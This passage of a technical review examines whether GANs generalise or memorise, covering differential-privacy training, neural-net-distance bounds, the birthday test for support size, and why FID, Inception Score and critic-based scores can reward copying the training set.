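With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, whatever else the attacker knows.

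Training a GAN with differential privacy requires protecting only the discriminator. At each update, the training algorithm limits the size of every real example's gradient and then adds random noise. The generator learns from the discriminator without going back to the data, so the same ε and δ cover both. *privGAN* (2020) warns that training this way greatly reduces image quality and variety.

Without the noise, indirect training sets no useful limit, because the discriminator can reveal the whole training set, as Hayes and colleagues found. In the census example, the telltale country appeared in 92% of tables with the person and in none without. If its true probability without the person is zero, δ must be at least 0.92 for any ε. Yao and colleagues used about 500 models of each kind, so the true probability could be as high as 0.6%, but even then a negligible δ would require an ε of about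 5.

Noise in the discriminator would not prevent this leak if the generator takes its list of countries directly from the table. The list would have to come from a public source, or its construction would have to be private as well.

In practice, people may add too little noise for the privacy guarantee to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues used the most noise that still produced good images of faces, and their ε was above 10¹⁰, which is too large to rule out any attack. The noise made their own attacks less accurate, but still better than guessing. Training took ten times as long.

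The guarantee also covers only one training example at a time. If someone has 300 photographs in the training set, their effective ε can be 300 times as large, so a strict value of 0.1 can rise to 30, which is too weak to give meaningful protection. To protect people like the 80 in Webster and colleagues' test, training would have to treat all of a person's photographs as a single example.

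## Why the absence of copies does not show generalisation

A generator can pass every test for copies and still have learned little about the population, like the one that makes only 40 new faces. The third view adds the theoretical claim that a discriminator of limited size can't detect every such failure, so a generator with too little variety can do almost as well in training as one that has learned the population.

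### When the measured distance misleads

Training only ever compares samples with samples. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked when such a comparison tells us anything about the distributions behind the samples. By their definition, a generator generalises under a distance d, with error ε, if with high probability

$$\big|\,d(p_{\text{data}},p_g)-d(\hat p_{\text{data}},\hat p_g)\,\big|\le\varepsilon$$

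Here p̂_data and p̂_g are the empirical distributions of the training set and of a finite list of generated samples. The definition requires the distance we can measure to match the distance we care about, but neither has to be small. A generator of television static meets this requirement under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because both distances are log 2.

Their Lemma 1 shows how much the two distances can differ. The population is a normal distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each, so a typical point has length about 1, and the training set is m points drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the population and the training set is log 2, its maximum, for any m. The Wasserstein distance, here the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, is at least 1.1 unless m is exponentially large in d.

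The Wasserstein result follows from how distances behave in high dimensions. Two independent points lie about √2, or 1.41, apart. This distance varies so little that, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training points, the chance that a new point lies within 1.2 of any training point is below 10⁻²⁷. Turning the training set into the population therefore means moving nearly all the probability a distance of at least 1.2.

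| What the generator outputs | Measured distance from the training set | True distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| New points, in exactly the population's proportions | Jensen–Shannon log 2, Wasserstein at least 1.1 | 0 on both |
| The training points, equally often | About 0 on both | Jensen–Shannon log 2, Wasserstein at least 1.1 |

A generator that copies its training examples scores better than the perfect generator on both measured distances. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the two samples doesn't solve the problem for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays within 1/m of log 2.

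The lemma partly reflects a weakness in the distances. A generator that outputs only the point at the centre is about 1 from the population in Wasserstein distance. This is closer than a generator that reproduces the entire training set, though few people would prefer the generator that outputs a single point.

### What a limited discriminator can tell apart

A real discriminator doesn't compute either of these distances, because it can't take arbitrary values at every image. Arora and colleagues therefore defined the neural net distance, which allows only discriminators from a class F of networks with at most p parameters:

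$$d_{F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in F}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\Big|$$

If the best network in the class gives real images an average score of 0.8 and generated ones 0.3, the distance is 0.5.

This distance does generalise in their sense. Theorem 3.1, in its form for the simple difference above, says that if both samples contain at least

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

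examples, the measured and true distances differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). Here c is a constant and L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters.

The proof relies on counting discriminators. For one fixed discriminator, the average score on m examples is usually within about 1/√m of the population average, and the chance of an error as large as ε shrinks exponentially in ε²m. Training can choose from infinitely many discriminators, but networks with almost equal parameters give almost equal scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of roughly e^(p log(Lp/ε)) networks. Once ε²m is large enough compared with p log(Lp/ε), the average is accurate for every network on the grid at once.

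Corollary 3.2 applies this to the training set. If the number of training images m is above the bound, the training set is within ε of the population, so a discriminator with p parameters can't distinguish the population from a distribution on about p/ε² images, up to logarithmic factors.

Measured by such a discriminator, three very different generators are all within ε of the training set: one that reproduces the training set, one that matches the population, and one that produces only a fixed list of m images drawn from the population, none of them in the training set. A generator therefore gains almost nothing by copying, which weakens the second view, since that view relied on an unlimited discriminator to make copying the unique optimum. But a generator also gains almost nothing by producing the population's full variety, so training can end with one that produces only a fixed list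 of images.

The guarantee also holds throughout training, as long as the number of updates isn't exponentially large. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the generator's indirect relation to the real data, since the bound on the real examples holds for every discriminator whatever the generator does. The bound therefore also holds when the generator has memorised all of those examples.

They also proved that a generator with limited variety can leave the discriminator doing little better than guessing. If a small network can produce any single image, a mixture of about p/ε² such networks is enough, again up to logarithmic factors, and one larger network can imitate the mixture. They suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, the images could look realistic to us even when the GAN hasn't learned the distribution.

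### How far the bound reaches

For a discriminator with 10 million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is a billion. The logarithm multiplies this by about 18 if L is 1, and the constant c is unknown. The celebrity-face dataset used in many of these studies has about 200,000 photographs, and a large dataset of bedroom photographs has about 3 million. Even without the logarithm and with c set to 1, 200,000 photographs would be enough only for discriminators with up to 2,000 parameters.

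For ordinary GANs, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the discriminator treats the training set and the population alike. It doesn't show that the discriminator treats them differently either, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. BigGAN's overfitted discriminator shows that a large network can learn to recognise its training images, which the theorem rules out when the bound is met.

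The corollary also allows for a lot of variety at this scale. A generator that produced a billion different faces would have less variety than the population, but it wouldn't normally be called collapsed. If real GANs have far less variety than that, the bound alone doesn't explain why.

Other theorists have studied when a small neural net distance shows that two distributions are close. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, proved that even with single-neuron discriminators, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This is compatible with Corollary 3.2, which concerns distances that are small but not zero. With a small class of discriminators, the distance between two very different distributions may be tiny, but a larger class makes overfitting easier.

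*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, 2018) describes a way to avoid this trade-off. A discriminator only has to detect the failures that its own generator can produce. For example, an arbitrary list of a billion images may fool a discriminator, but a particular generator may be unable to produce such a list. If the discriminators can detect the failures their generators can produce, a GAN can learn the distribution in Wasserstein distance from a number of examples that grows only polynomially.

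Later work is divided. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) proves that GANs with suitable networks are consistent estimators, meaning that they approach the true distribution as the training set grows. *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* (2021) acknowledges, however, that the convergence rates in such theory are extremely slow for high-dimensional data. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) argues that a generator may not have learned the distribution even at the optimum of the game on the full population, where more photographs would not help.

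### The birthday test

None of these theorems establishes what kind of generator ordinary training produces. Training might avoid generators with little variety for reasons nobody has worked out. To check whether it does, Arora and Zhang estimated the support size of trained GANs from how often their samples repeat.

In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about a half, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator makes N different images equally often, a batch of s samples contains a repeat with probability of about

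$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

so repeats become likely when s is near √N. A GAN's outputs vary continuously and practically never match exactly, so the test looks for near-duplicates:

1. Generate a batch of s samples.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any would count as duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain duplicates, take s² as a rough estimate of the support size.

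For a DCGAN trained on the celebrity faces, at least half the batches of about 400 contained duplicates, which gives a support size of about 160,000, or 115,000 by the formula above. About 90% of batches of 640 contained duplicates, which would imply a support size of about 89,000, so the estimates from the two batch sizes agree reasonably well.

A program that picked photographs at random from the training set would need batches of about 530 to have a 50% chance of producing a duplicate. By this test, the DCGAN had less variety than its training set, but its duplicates weren't copies of training photographs.

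ALI, a GAN with an added encoder that maps images back to latent vectors, did better. A sample of about 1,000 of its faces had a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which implies a support size of about a million, or five times the training set. But the encoder doesn't guarantee variety. Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that the objective for such GANs can also come close to its optimum when the generator has collapsed.

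The results varied between categories even within one generator. Arora and Zhang took a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and tested each category separately. Duplicates became likely in batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but in batches of only 50 for cars and frogs. Squaring the batch sizes gives estimates of 250,000 and 2,500 distinct images per category, compared with 6,000 real images of each category in CIFAR-10.

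Arora and Zhang also widened a DCGAN's discriminator in steps until it was about 64 times its original size. The estimated support size grew almost in proportion at first and then levelled off. This pattern fits the theory, although a larger discriminator could also improve a generator for unrelated reasons. They described the experiment as a crude first test.

### How much weight the birthday test can bear

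The estimate depends on what people regard as a duplicate, and for this reason Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) criticise the test's high variance and bias in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*. The celebrity collection shows about 11,000 people, so if each appeared equally often, a batch of 400 real photographs would contain about seven pairs showing the same person. A judge has to distinguish such pairs from near-identical pictures. Running the test on real photographs would show how often judges confuse the two, but Arora and Zhang report no such control.

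The automatic search can also miss duplicates. That would make the true support size smaller than the estimate, so Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper bounds.

Uneven probabilities are a bigger problem. If a generator made the same face once in every 240 samples, half its batches of 400 would contain that face at least twice, even if all its other faces were different. We would then estimate a support size of 160,000 for a generator with practically unlimited variety. For batches of 50, as with the cars and frogs, an image that appeared once in every 30 samples would have the same effect.

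In a batch of 900 bedroom images from a DCGAN, Arora and Zhang counted 43 corrupted ones with the same noise pattern. Among the rest, even the most similar pairs didn't look alike. They argue that such unevenness is itself a failure of training, which is true, but filtering out one bad image is much easier than training a generator to produce a million new ones. Their test most directly measures the chance that two samples match, which for the DCGAN faces was about 1 in 115,000.

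Arora and Zhang concluded from their results that GANs fall well short of the target distribution, whereas *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* called the test crude and took the same results to suggest that the support could be quite large relative to the training set. The figures may also have changed between the 2017 preprint and the published version, for which Manisha and Gujar's (2018) survey of GAN theory, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, gives support sizes of 640,000 and 1 million. On those figures, both GANs had more variety than their training set, so the claim that one had less depends on the preprint.

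*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with FaceNet, a network used to tell whether two pictures show the same face. The paper estimated a support size of about 60,000 for a GAN trained on 20,000 faces at 128 × 128 pixels, three times the size of the training set. We can't compare this directly with ALI's factor of five, because the criteria for matching faces differ from those a person uses to spot duplicate pictures. These GANs are also older than BigGAN and StyleGAN, so we can't use their support sizes as estimates for the larger models.

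### Scores that a copy of the training set wins

The usual quality scores don't settle whether a GAN has generalised, because a copy of the training set does well on them even against held-out images. The formula for FID shows why. It compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the Inception features of real and generated images:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

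where r marks real images and g generated ones. The training set's mean and covariance are close to those of any other large sample from the same population, so a generator that replays it gets a low, and therefore good, FID.

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2019), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared a GAN's images with the training set itself on CIFAR-10. The GAN had an FID of 38.6 against held-out images, while the training set had 5.63, where lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when the classifier labels images confidently and the images cover all the labels evenly. On this measure, the GAN scored 6.49 and the training set 11.3.

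On small ImageNet pictures, memorising 32 training images was enough to beat a well-trained GAN on the Inception Score, and memorising 1,024 was enough to beat it on FID.

Metrics that separate quality from variety can be even easier to score well on by memorising. In one popular pair, precision and recall, recall is calculated by drawing a sphere around each generated image, reaching to a nearby generated image, and counting how many real images fall inside the spheres. Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that a generator can get perfect scores by memorising only the two training images that are farthest apart. Each sphere then reaches the other image and contains every training image, so recall is perfect. Precision is also perfect because both images are real.

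The problem also arises outside photography. *Learning Generative Models of Tissue Organization with Supervised GANs* (2020) compared GANs that generate images of cells with a trivial baseline whose variety was largely limited to that of the dataset. The baseline looked perfect on cell shapes and overall statistics, so the researchers added a birthday test.

Gulrajani and colleagues explain the weakness with an argument similar to the birthday test. If m samples are enough to estimate a score accurately, a generator that has memorised m² images must score almost the same as the distribution the images came from, because it will rarely repeat an image in a batch of m. A score can therefore detect copying only if estimating it requires a large sample. For a training set of 50,000 images, a score that needs only about 224 samples can barely distinguish copying from learning.

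### A score that copying does not win

Their remedy is to train a new network, the critic, from scratch to separate generated images from held-out real ones. The score is how well the critic succeeds, so lower is better for the generator. This is again a neural net distance, but the critic is shown up to 25 million generated images. If the generator can produce only a small set of images, the critic can learn to recognise them.

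A generator passes if it scores better than the training set does. On CIFAR-10 the results against held-out images were:

| Source of the images | Critic's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GAN | 12.97 |
| The training set, memorised | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel | 16.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 18.11 |

By this measure, the GAN was closer to the population than its own training set was. This is better evidence of generalisation than a low copy count, because neither copying the training set nor producing a few dozen new images would produce that result. On the small ImageNet pictures, a model would have to memorise more than a million images to match a GAN. With a critic a quarter as wide, 32,768 images were enough, as we would expect if a smaller critic is less sensitive to variety.

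The comparison may favour GANs, though. The critic closely resembles a GAN's discriminator and has the same objective as the GAN it was used to evaluate, which may be why the other two models did worse than memorisation. Held-out images are also scarce, and a critic large enough to learn a generator's images can learn the held-out ones too. Across 64 GANs, Gulrajani and colleagues found that scores from 10,000 held-out images correlated strongly with scores from 1.29 million.

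In a longer run, a GAN with 18 million parameters was trained on 50,000 images. A substantial gap opened between its scores against training images and held-out images, but both scores kept improving. The GAN was learning about the population while also becoming biased towards its training set.

Thanh-Tung and Tran found a way to get a good score from the critic by copying. They took 1,000 handwritten digits, added fresh random noise each time they fed one to the critic, and got a much better score than with all 60,000 clean digits. Because the noise never repeated, the critic couldn't learn to recognise the copies, though a person could still read them. When they used a fixed set of 60,000 noisy images instead, more noise made the score worse, as it should.

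Their attack is a good reason not to use the original score as a competitive benchmark. It is weaker evidence against the CIFAR-10 result. When Thanh-Tung and Tran scored real GANs both ways, the difference was small, which suggests that GAN samples contain little of this noise. A stricter check on CIFAR-10 would compare the GAN with noisy copies of the training set, using a fixed number of samples from each.

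### Memorisation, convergence and recovery

Another test of generalisation, used by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, is to train two diffusion models on separate data and compare the images they produce from identical noise. If the images match, neither model can be relying on its own training examples. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyses what this agreement does and doesn't establish.

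They used a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data are normally distributed in d dimensions, with the same variance in every direction except one, u, where the variance is larger by β. This direction stands for the main hidden factor in the data, such as which community each member of a social network belongs to. The model estimates the covariance from n examples and turns a latent vector z into a sample with that covariance. Maillard and Goldt then track three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

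- **Memorisation** is the similarity between a sample and the training example it most resembles.
- **Convergence** is the similarity between the outputs of two models trained on separate data, for the same z.
- **Latent recovery** is how well the two models agree on the most important direction in the data.

Memorisation disappears first, after relatively few examples. Convergence rises gradually as n becomes comparable to d. Latent recovery stays at zero until n/d exceeds 1/β² and then rises sharply.

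With d = 3,072 and β = 0.5, for instance, the threshold is 12,288 examples. At 3,072 examples, memorisation is only about 0.1 and convergence has reached 0.72, so a test for copies would find none and two models would produce similar samples. Yet neither model would have learned anything reliable about the main direction, which is the most important structure in the data.

Maillard and Goldt link convergence and latent recovery to different distances from the true distribution. In their model, convergence controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, which depends on the bulk of the data, while latent recovery controls the largest discrepancy along any single direction. So a model can be close to the true distribution by one distance but not by the other, even when it has no discriminator.

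They also warn that convergence can fail completely as a test when the data fall into separate groups. Two models that have learned the same few groups will match each other but still miss the rest, much as two collapsed generators might make the same 40 faces.

The exact results are for linear models, and the experiments on real images used linear and diffusion models. The convergence test doesn't carry over easily to GANs. A diffusion model's noise has the same shape as an image, which gives two models a common starting point. Nothing ties a GAN's latent vector to a particular image, so two GANs could learn the same distribution and still turn the same z into different faces. A test for GANs would have to compare whole sets of samples instead.

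### What interpolation and synthetic data add

People who think GANs generalise often point to interpolation. If we move gradually from one latent vector to another, the generated image also changes gradually, and the images in between are often convincing. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Aiylam, Alam and Wang, 2018), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes an early DCGAN experiment in which the in-between images were meaningful rather than simple blends of the two endpoints.

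Convincing intermediate images between two faces are evidence against pure copying, which would require abrupt changes from one training photograph to another. They show that the generator has learned some ways in which faces can vary.

However, smooth interpolation is weak evidence of how much of the population the generator covers. The DCGAN faces in the birthday test could have come from a generator that interpolates smoothly between a limited range of faces. A straight line between two latent vectors can also pass through regions that ordinary sampling almost never reaches. In 100 dimensions, the midpoint of two random latent vectors has a length of about 7, compared with the usual 10, so the images near the middle of the line aren't typical samples.

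Useful synthetic data would be stronger evidence of generalisation, because a classifier trained on generated images has to work on real ones. Aiylam and colleagues report a 2017 study by Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry that tried this with several popular GANs. Hundreds of thousands of generated images were about as useful for training as a few hundred real ones. The GANs had evidently learned something about the labels, but their images were far less varied than the same number of real images would be. Many of the GANs also produced some categories much more often than others, although ALI came close to an even balance.

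Those GANs are old, and a better generator could do much better on the same test. But a good result would not be enough to show generalisation, because a classifier would learn as much from perfect copies of the training set as from the originals. The generated images are evidence of generalisation only if a classifier trained on them together with the original training set does better on held-out images than one trained on the original set alone.
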